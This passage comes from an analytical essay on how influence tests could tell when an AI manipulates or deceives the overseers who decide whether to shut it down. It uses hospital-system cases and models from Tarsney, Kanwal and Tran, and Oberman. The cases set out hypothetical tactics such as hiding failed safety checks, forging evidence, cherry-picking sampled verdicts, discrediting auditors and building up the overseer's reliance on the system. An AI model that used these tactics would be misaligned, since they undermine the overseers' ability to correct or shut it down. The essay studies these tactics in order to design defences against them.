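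For beliefs, he measures distance with probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is unsafe, but would put it at 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers the estimate to 20% is deceptive. One that raises it to 80% is not, because the estimate is then 20 points from 60% instead of 30, but one that raises it to 95% is deceptive because the estimate is then 35 points away.

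Having separate definitions of manipulation and deception helps with the fire alarm case. The lie isn't manipulative with respect to the transfer, because it leads the overseer to halt, but it is deceptive about whether there is a fire. A system that had to pass both tests could not lie to get its overseer to make the right decision. Tarsney doesn't require manipulation to be covert, since people can know that an advertisement is trying to manipulate them and still fall for it.

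Tarsney also rejects standards that use the facts or the person's true interests directly. An AI that aimed only to give people justified beliefs might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects from those who would overreact to it. His definition instead depends on what these people would endorse after seeing the evidence, even if they still overreact. It therefore protects some mistakes, but it also keeps the AI from deciding which informed opinions to respect.

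The limit to publicly available information is a problem for overseers because much of what bears on shutting down a system is in private logs or may be available only to the system. Suppose a system has found a flaw in its own safety checks but reassures its overseer that it passed them. If the flaw is not in any public record, the overseer might endorse keeping the system running even under semi-ideal conditions, and the reassurance would then pass the test. A test for overseers would need to count at least the records they are entitled to see, and preferably the information that only the system has.

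Tarsney estimates that testing even one model directly would take thousands of hours of human work. Researchers would have to compare people's beliefs and choices before they used the model, after they used it, and after a long period of informed reflection. He therefore proposes "defensive systems", separate AI systems that flag misleading statements and add missing context. He would also require AI-generated content to identify the model and prompt that produced it, and to include the model's unedited output. These measures would give people more of the information that semi-ideal conditions require, instead of relying on an AI to predict what they would say if they had it.

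In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026), Berger criticizes Tarsney's definition of deception because it depends only on behaviour. Suppose the hospital agent relies on an outdated manual and tells the overseer that the database repairs its own errors. This statement may be deceptive under Tarsney's definition, even though the agent is just mistaken. Berger argues that this kind of definition doesn't match the ordinary idea of strategic deception, includes relatively harmless cases, and gives researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model.

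Berger proposes instead that a system strategically deceives someone only if it causes them to believe something false, represents it as false, and acts as it does because it aims to make them believe it. Berger counts any internal states that guide behaviour in the right way as "beliefs" and "desires", and thinks even a thermostat has very simple ones.

Tarsney could accept most of this, since he wanted a standard for the effects of AI statements and Berger wants to identify the most dangerous deceivers. An overseer has reason to care about both, because an honest error about the database can ruin the records and a system that lies on purpose will probably lie again. Berger doesn't discuss Tarsney's definition of manipulation, but the same criticism would apply to it, because it also ignores how the statement came about.

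### Judging influence afterwards

Tarsney compares a person's choices with what that person would endorse if better informed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) worry about AI systems that gradually change what people care about. They think designers can't avoid such changes and should set limits on them. Their model tracks the state of the world and a person's beliefs and preferences at each step of an interaction.

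One of their limits is called reflective endorsement. Let τ be everything that happens during the interaction and θ_T the person's preferences when it ends. A way of running the system is allowed only if

D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back with those final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Someone who would rather the interaction had gone differently, in a way that was readily possible, has a high D.

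This differs from both the ideal self and the ideal advisor because the judge is the person's actual later self. They may know no more about the relevant facts than they did at the start, and they look back on what happened instead of choosing for themselves or advising their earlier self. The AI has also helped form the preferences they use to judge it. Suppose a system spends six months persuading its overseer that shutting it down would be cruel. If the overseer is fully convinced by the end, D is low and the influence passes the test. Arbital's definition of what is right instead uses the person's mind before the influence.

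The result also depends on the endpoint designers choose. An overseer who trusts a system might be pleased with it after a month, regret that trust after a year, and feel grateful after five. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and use a fixed endpoint for simplicity.

Besides using reflective endorsement, Kanwal and Tran limit how far the system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under some other policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, teaching by a human tutor. They limit both the gap at each step and the total of the gaps. Suppose a system makes an overseer less willing to shut it down, so that the gap is one point in the first week, two in the second, and so on. The gaps add up to 10 points after four weeks and 15 after five, so a total limit of 12 would stop this in the fifth week. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on each step to slow change, but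 as written it restricts only the size of the gap, so it would allow a sudden jump that stayed under the cap.

Under another limit, a system should not, on average, increase a person's factual errors about matters that shape their preferences. This part of the proposal comes closest to full information, though it only stops the system from making people's errors worse. It would rule out winning over the overseer with false stories but might allow a careful selection of true ones.

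Kanwal and Tran also discuss an alternative by Carroll and others, which avoids choosing one standpoint. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always meets this condition, and they expect it would often be the only policy recommended. They conclude that designers have to decide which changes count as improvements, and they present their own limits as one reasonable set among others.

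### Which advisors people choose

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of AI advisor people prefer. The 121 participants, all adults in the United States or the United Kingdom, first filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation. Each dilemma set two values against each other, and the researchers treated a participant's values as favouring the option linked to the higher-scoring value.

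Three advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended going to the party because being there shows care. A second recommended going because it would help the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

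In 40% of choices, they picked the advisor that shared their values but recommended the option they did not favour. They picked the advisor that matched both their values and their favoured option 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the option 29% of the time. The first advisor's leads over the other two, about 8 and 10 percentage points, were statistically significant. The difference between the other two was not, so the results do not clearly show that people cared about the reasons when the recommendation stayed the same.

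Participants then imagined using the advisors for new tasks, without seeing the advisors' responses. The earlier preference weakened, and no advisor was a clear favourite. People also became less willing to use any of them as the advisor's role grew, rejecting all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message, and 38% of choices about who should act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both involved the same six situations, while drafting involved different ones.

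These choices were hypothetical, and the questionnaire scores were not informed verdicts, because nobody gave the participants more facts and asked what they would then decide. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a person might not choose the option their scores favoured. Some participants may therefore have preferred the dissenting advisor because they agreed with it, while others may have wanted to hear another view.

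The study is more directly relevant to who should act on an informed verdict. Participants were much more willing to hear an AI's recommendation than to let the AI carry it out, even when the advisor was built around their own values. This result fits Tarsney's standard, which leaves the decision with the person, better than it fits Arbital's plan, in which the AI does what informed people would want it to do.

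| Proposal | Whose verdict | What changes about them | Choice or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Fred's boxes | Fred | he knows where the diamond is | choice |
| Decision model, in the comment to crazy88 and Muehlhauser | a model of the person | it has the AI's beliefs | choice |
| Arbital, plan for a superintelligence | existing people, where they agree | the AI's knowledge and speed, better self-knowledge and self-control | what they would want the AI to do |
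| Tarsney | the person the AI addresses | they have seen the available information and had time to think | advice |
| Kanwal and Tran, reflective endorsement | the person at the end of the interaction | whatever changed during the interaction | neither, since they judge what has already happened |

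## Both formulations applied to an overseer's decisions

Few of the people who proposed an informed verdict for AI explain why they chose one formulation over the other. Tarsney does, but he was considering AI statements to anyone, including advertisements and political messages, rather than overseers deciding whether to approve an AI system or shut it down. Nobody seems to have asked directly which formulation an overseer's influence test should use. More generally, researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

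Three small cases help narrow the choice. They use illustrative numbers to represent how good or bad a result would be for a hospital and its patients, and only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

### A repair the overseer cannot make

An AI system that schedules a hospital's operations has developed a fault. The overseer, A, can shut it down or try to repair it while it runs. A+ could repair it, which would have a value of 10, but A would get the repair wrong, which would have a value of −50. A shutdown has a value of −2, because staff would have to do the scheduling by hand for a day.

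If A+ were in charge, A+ would repair the system, because the repair would be worth 10 and a shutdown −2. As an advisor, A+ wants A to shut it down, because a repair attempted by A would be worth −50. Suppose the system urges A to attempt the repair. As in the overnight transfer, the message passes a test based on the ideal self but fails one based on the ideal advisor, even if every sentence in it is true.

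Tubert's rule that the advisor takes A's abilities as given leads to the same answer. But abilities come in degrees. If A has a probability *p* of succeeding, the attempt is worth

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 50,

which is better than −2 only if *p* is above 0.8. An advisor would therefore tell a skilled overseer to go ahead. The system can also change *p*. If it gives A step-by-step instructions that raise the chance of success from 40% to 90%, the attempt is worth 4, and a message urging the repair passes the advisor's test. The same message without the instructions fails. The figures leave out one cost, which is that an overseer who follows instructions they don't understand has handed over some control.

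The result also depends on the baseline, which for Tarsney is what people would have done if the speaker had said nothing. Suppose A would otherwise have ignored the fault, an outcome valued at −80. Urging the repair moves A to −50, so it counts as an improvement, even though advising a shutdown would have moved A to −2. A system that aims to stay on could exploit this baseline by steering its overseer to the least bad option that leaves it running. A test for overseers should therefore also compare a message with the other things the system could have told them.

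### An update that may be unsafe

A now has to decide whether to install an update to the scheduling system. On A's evidence, the update has an 80% chance of being safe. A can approve it, reject it, or first run a test that would establish whether it is safe, then act on the result.

| Option | If the update is safe | If the update is unsafe | Expected value on A's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at once | 10 | −100 | −12 |
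| Test first | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approving at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The test reduces the payoff by 1 either way, so testing first has an expected value of 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.

Suppose the update is safe. A+ knows this and, if in charge, would approve it at once. An ideal advisor who looks only at outcomes also wants A to approve it at once, even though A doesn't know it is safe, because immediate approval scores 10 and testing first scores 9. If the update were unsafe, the same advisor would want A to reject it at once, which scores 0, rather than test it first, which scores −1, so this advisor never recommends the test. A system that talked A out of testing a safe update would therefore pass under both formulations.

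This weakens the usual argument for advice. In the film case, A+ wants A to look up the starting time because A would otherwise probably arrive late. Yet A+ would be even happier if A skipped the search and happened to leave at the right moment. An overseer can approve an update with one click, so A can get the best result by luck, and an advisor who cares only about results wants A to do so.

To get the right answer, A+ has to recommend what makes most sense given A's evidence. This evidence-bound advisor still reasons without error, but doesn't use private knowledge of how things will turn out. It tells A to test first, regardless of whether the update is in fact safe. This advice doesn't depend much on the 80% figure, because with these payoffs testing is the best option whenever the chance that the update is safe is between 10% and 99%.

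### Jackson's doctor

The update case closely resembles an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, which Kiesewetter quotes and discusses in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011). Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. One drug will very likely relieve it without curing it. One of two other drugs would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Clearly she should give him the first drug, although she knows it isn't the best of the three. A is in the same position. Approving the update would be better than testing it if it is safe, and rejecting it would be better if it isn't, so A knows that testing isn't the best option but should still choose it.

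Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. Objectivists, such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that what people ought to do doesn't depend on what they know, so Jill ought to give John whichever drug is the cure. Perspectivists, such as H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, hold that what people ought to do depends on their beliefs or evidence. Kiesewetter defends a version based on evidence, partly because a version based on beliefs would seem to let people escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth.

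Objectivists can say that Jill would deserve blame for gambling with John's life, even though one of the two gambles is what she ought to do. Kiesewetter replies that this doesn't explain how she could be guided to the safe drug, because she knows that giving it is not what she objectively ought to do. If rational people intend to do what they think they ought to, an objectivist doctor would have to rule out the safe drug and take a 50% risk of killing a patient who has a rash.

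Others try to avoid the dispute by giving "ought" several senses, so that Jill ought to do one thing relative to her evidence and another relative to all the facts. Kiesewetter accepts that such distinctions can be useful, but points out that Jill can't intend both to give a drug and not to give it. She needs a single answer when she decides. The designers of an influence test are in a similar position, because they have to choose one classification for a message that discourages testing.

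Kiesewetter notes that full-information accounts of reasons, including Smith's, imply objectivism about reasons. That may be acceptable in a theory of reasons, but it causes problems when the theory is used as a standard for influencing someone who has to decide now.

The objection to objectivism also applies to standards that depend on what somebody else knows. Thomson later suggested, roughly, that what people ought to do depends only on facts that are or could be available to some human being. Kiesewetter answers that a doctor who held this view and knew that some unreachable colleague had identified the cure would still have to gamble. Tarsney's standard raises the same issue because his informed person has seen everything relevant that is publicly available. Suppose another hospital has posted proof of the update's safety on a website that A has never heard of but A's informed counterpart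 has read. Tarsney asks what that counterpart would consider "rational or otherwise appropriate" for A in A's actual circumstances. Since he adopted the advice model to allow for missing information, he probably counts A's ignorance of the website among those circumstances, but he doesn't say so in his definition.

### What counts as the overseer's evidence

If the advisor may use only A's evidence, the advisor's purpose is unclear. Kiesewetter considers a bystander who knows which drug would cure John. The only good advice to Jill is to give that drug, but on her present evidence she ought to give the safe one, so the advice seems false.

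His solution is to judge what Jill ought to do by the evidence she has when she acts. When the bystander tells her which drug is the cure, he gives her the evidence that makes his advice true. But if she can't hear him, or has good reason to mistrust him, she ought to give the safe drug. If her mistrust is unreasonable, she ought to take his advice, because she has good evidence and is ignoring it.

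Overseers often have good grounds for mistrust, since they are there in case the system is unreliable. Suppose the scheduling system assures A that the update is safe. It would always give this assurance for a safe update, but might also give it for an unsafe one. A is justified in skipping the test only if the assurance raises the probability of safety from 80% to more than 99%, which requires that the system would give it for fewer than about 4% of unsafe updates. If the system would give it for 20% of them, the probability rises only to about 95%, and A should still run the test. A proof that A can check would be much more useful than an assurance.

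However, relying on the evidence A has when acting creates a loophole. A system could hide a failed safety check, and approval might then be sensible given the remaining evidence. It could also forge evidence until the probability of safety reached 99.5%. Approving at once would then be worth 9.45 and testing only 8.95, so the forgery would lead the evidence-bound advisor to recommend approval.

Kiesewetter's later refinement closes part of this loophole. He suggests that what people ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence they would have by then if they looked for it as they ought to. If Jill has a night to prepare and good reason to spend it reading medical journals, the relevant evidence includes what she would find in them, even if she goes to bed instead. It doesn't include a discovery she could have learned about only by phoning a former colleague she had no reason to phone. Similarly,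 an overseer's evidence should include the logs a careful overseer would have read, so that a system can't change the standard by talking A out of reading them.

The system could still conceal something that no careful search would uncover. Kiesewetter admits that, on his view, sharing such information doesn't help Jill find out what she ought to do. It helps her in another way, because she also cares about John's health and the information puts her in a better position to protect it. An influence test would therefore need a separate rule requiring the system to disclose what it knows.

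The repair case shows why this rule matters. Suppose A has just passed a course in maintaining the system and reasonably thinks the repair has a 90% chance of success, but the course didn't cover this kind of fault. On A's evidence the attempt is worth 4, so an evidence-bound advisor recommends it, and the system may urge A to begin a repair that the system knows will fail. If the system has to tell A what the course left out, A's evidence changes and the advisor recommends a shutdown. With disclosure, an evidence-bound advisor gives the right answer about both the update and the repair. Without disclosure, this advisor is right only about the update, and an advisor who looks only at outcomes is right only about the repair.

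### The overseer's role

So far, the numbers have measured what is good for the hospital and its patients. Railton's account is about what is good for A, which can be quite different. Suppose A will get a bonus worth 5 to A if the update goes ahead and is safe. If it goes wrong, A will have to find another job, a loss of 10 for A. The test would take up a weekend, a loss of 3. For A, approving at once is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and testing is worth 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1. An evidence-bound advisor concerned only with A's good would tell A to skip the test.

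An account of A's reasons for action can include A's duties to patients, but only to the extent that A+ cares about them, and full information doesn't guarantee that A+ will. Designers could instead ask what A+ would want A to do as the hospital's overseer, given the responsibilities that A accepted. This would also soften Rosati's objection. An overseer who agreed to protect patients can't question their informed self's concern for patients as easily as the tactless woman can ask why she should care what a more empathetic version of herself wants.

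The drawback is that the more the role determines the verdict, the less the verdict depends on this particular overseer, and the more A+ resembles an ideal officeholder. A system might then decide that A was failing in the role and that it owed its loyalty to the role rather than to A. Corrigibility still requires the system to accept A's order to shut down. The role can help determine what the system may tell A, but it should not permit the system to overrule A.

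The overseer's role provides another argument for the evidence-bound advisor. Kiesewetter mentions that some philosophers become perspectivists because what people ought to do seems connected to what they are responsible for doing. Overseers have to answer for their decisions. If A approves the untested update and it turns out to be safe, the hospital saves the cost of a test, but A still can't give a patient's family a good reason for taking a 20% risk.

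### When informed versions of the overseer disagree

The repair and update cases assume that A+ gives one answer. But A could become informed at different times and by different routes, and the resulting versions of A might disagree. Suppose five informed versions of A consider whether to keep the scheduling system running. They all have the same facts, but some learned them after a year of working with the system and others after studying its past failures. Three advise A to keep it running, and two advise A to shut it down.

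Under majority rule, the informed verdict is to continue. Under a unanimity rule there is no verdict, so designers have to choose a default. If they require all five versions to approve before the system may encourage A to keep it running, any one of them can block that encouragement.

The better rule depends on which mistakes matter more. Suppose the system is dangerous and each version independently has a 30% chance of missing this. A majority would miss it about 16% of the time, and all five would miss it only about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the system is harmless and each version has a 10% chance of objecting anyway. A majority would object less than 1% of the time, but at least one version would object about 41% of the time. If a disaster is 50 times as bad as a needless shutdown, requiring unanimous approval looks better unless dangerous systems are very rare. The advantage is probably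 smaller in practice, because versions of one person share many blind spots, so their mistakes won't be independent. And if the five disagree about priorities, such as how much delay is acceptable for a little more safety, their disagreement may not involve any mistake.

Rosati's second tier also requires that A, thinking clearly, would care what each informed version wants. Suppose two of the three versions who favour continuing became informed partly by reading a moving history of the system, written by the system itself, and A regards anyone who has read it as compromised. The condition then excludes those two, which changes the vote from 3–2 for continuing to 2–1 for shutting down.

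The condition can also have the opposite effect. Suppose A accepts all three informed versions that favour continuing, but rejects the two that favour a shutdown because they relied on an auditor whom A distrusts. The accepted versions are then unanimous. If A's distrust is unfair, A has excluded the two versions most able to correct it. A system could exploit this by spending months undermining the auditor's reputation, which would change which versions A is willing to listen to without having to change what any of them advises.

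### Who estimates the informed verdict

Nobody can interview A+, so someone has to estimate the verdict. The AI system often knows most about the decision, but it may also be the system that A is deciding whether to shut down. Even a slight bias in its judgment could then change the estimated verdict. In the repair case, the advisor recommends a repair only if A's chance of success is above 80%. If the true chance is 75%, the attempt is worth −5, and A should shut the system down. A system that puts the chance at 85% will value the attempt at 1 and conclude that it may encourage A to try.

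A biased estimate can be hard to spot when it comes from a sample. Suppose A's informed versions are evenly split on whether to keep the system running. A random panel of five then has a 50% chance of producing a majority in favour. If the system secretly drew five such panels and reported only the most favourable one, it could show its overseer a majority in favour about 97% of the time. Designers could prevent this by fixing the sampling method in advance and having someone else carry it out.

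One way to divide the work is to use what Tarsney calls defensive systems, which are separate AI systems that check other systems' statements. He suggests training them by rewarding statements whose effects on people's beliefs and choices match what people conclude after sustained inquiry. He admits that collecting the training data would be expensive, but thinks developers would need to collect it only about once per generation of AI.

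A hospital could do something similar on a smaller scale by giving several qualified people the full records of past decisions and a week to study them. It would then ask them what the overseer on duty should have done with the skills and evidence available at the time. The hospital would have to hide how each decision turned out, or reviewers might approve of lucky gambles. Their answers would not be A+'s verdict, but the hospital could use them to check whether a system's estimates were biased toward keeping the system running.

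### Before or after the influence

Any such estimate needs a starting point, because an AI system may already have changed A by the time A decides. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post about AI alignment, describes the underlying problem as unsolved. People's goals are not fully determined to begin with and can be manipulated, so it is hard to find a principled difference between counselling and brainwashing.

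Starting from the current A would reward a system for having changed A's priorities, but starting from A as they were before encountering the system would ignore everything they have properly learned since. An overseer who has seen a data breach may rightly care more about privacy than they did a year ago. Designers could try to remove only the changes the system caused, but some of those may be good, such as a change that came from its truthful report about the breach.

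Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, takes how a person acts without the AI as his baseline. He points out that one could in principle observe this when the system is first deployed. But people lose skills they don't use, so a baseline from the day of deployment may gradually stop matching how the person would act without the AI.

Suppose that a year ago A had an 85% chance of repairing the scheduling system. The system has handled every fault since then, and A's chance has fallen to 40%. Attempting the repair is worth 1 at an 85% chance and −26 at 40%. An advisor has to use today's abilities, since today's A would attempt the repair. But it would be a mistake to use today's priorities too if the system has changed them over the year.

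The relevant date may therefore differ for A's abilities, priorities and evidence. Abilities should be current. Priorities should come from before the system could influence them, with later changes included only if A would have accepted beforehand how they came about. Evidence should be what A would have now after a careful search. This resolves some of the difficulty, but A may have had no view beforehand about which ways of changing their mind were acceptable, and the system may be A's only source for some of the evidence.

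Basing the advice on A's current abilities also has a worrying side effect. The more skill A loses, the more often a sound advisor will tell A to leave things to the system. Each piece of advice may be right, but together the decisions leave A less and less able to oversee anything.

### Advice that changes how far people follow it

Oberman's model concerns a similar gradual loss of control. He considers an AI that can only give advice, which may seem safe because people are free to ignore it. In his model, a fraction ε of a person's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what the person would have done anyway. The AI's messages can change ε:

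ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades when the AI does nothing to maintain it, and η is how strongly a message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. The factor 1 − ε is the reliance left to gain, which shrinks as the person follows more of the advice.

Each round, the AI can either answer the person as helpfully as possible or cultivate reliance with a slightly less useful message. Its reward is the person's approval. Cultivating reliance immediately lowers approval by *c*, but people who already defer to the AI question its answers less, so every unit of reliance adds α to approval in each later round. Oberman proves that the AI gains from cultivating reliance only if it gives enough weight to future approval.

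In his numerical example, cultivating reliance raises it from zero to 0.01 and carries a penalty of 0.1, with α = 1 and no fading. The AI values each round at 95% of the one before. The first cultivating message adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, before discounting. If sessions last 15 rounds and reliance then returns to zero, the discounted gain is about 0.097, which is less than the penalty. With 16 rounds, it is about 0.102. The AI's best policy is therefore to cultivate reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round sessions, even though its goal is the same in both.

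If the relationship never resets, the same figures and Oberman's formula imply that the AI should cultivate for 64 rounds, until the person follows about 47% of its advice. One can put this into the update case. Suppose the system always recommends approving at once, and A follows the recommendation with probability ε and otherwise runs the test. A's decisions are then worth

7(1 − ε) − 12ε = 7 − 19ε

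on average. This falls below zero once A follows the advice more than about 37% of the time. At 47%, A would do better to reject every update without looking at it.

An influence test that examines messages one at a time could miss the change that leads to this. In Oberman's model, a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Suppose the system sends A many such messages, all accurate and each with a little praise for A's good judgment in agreeing. None moves A away from what A+ would want A to do that day, so they all pass under either formulation. The system urges A to skip a test only after A has stopped checking. That message fails an evidence-bound test, but by then A is much more likely to follow it.

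Oberman shows that a check at deployment has the same weakness, because it certifies a level of reliance that the AI can later raise. He considers two other safeguards. A cap on ε that the conversation can't change limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but it may leave the AI with a motive to build reliance up to the cap. Frequent resets can remove that motive, but a trusting person might still rely heavily on the AI within a session. Neither safeguard reverses past harm or restores lost skills, and both give up some useful advice.

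He also considers an AI that recommends only what the person was already going to do. The person loses nothing for now, but couldn't resist if the AI began recommending something else. This matters for corrigibility because an overseer who can no longer disagree with a system has lost control of it, even if its advice is still good. Carey and Everitt's definition forbids inappropriate influence on an overseer, and Oberman suggests that the growth of ε makes "inappropriate influence" precise. This criterion may be too broad, since an overseer can have good reason to rely more on a system that keeps passing independent checks.

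The model is deliberately simple. It represents a person's trust as a single number, although people may trust a system about schedules but not about safety. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, and it doesn't model changes in what people want, so it covers only part of the problem of choosing a baseline. The figures of fifteen and sixteen rounds follow from the chosen inputs, not from measurements of real users.

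An influence test could account for growing reliance by treating how often A independently checks the system's recommendations as a separate decision, alongside whether to approve today's update. An ideal self would not need to check, because A+ already knows which recommendations are sound. An advisor who looks only at outcomes would want A to check only the bad ones. An evidence-bound advisor would want A to keep checking a sample of all recommendations, including many that turn out to be correct, because A can't tell beforehand which are bad. By this last standard, a message that persuaded A to stop checking would fail the test even if the next recommendation were good.
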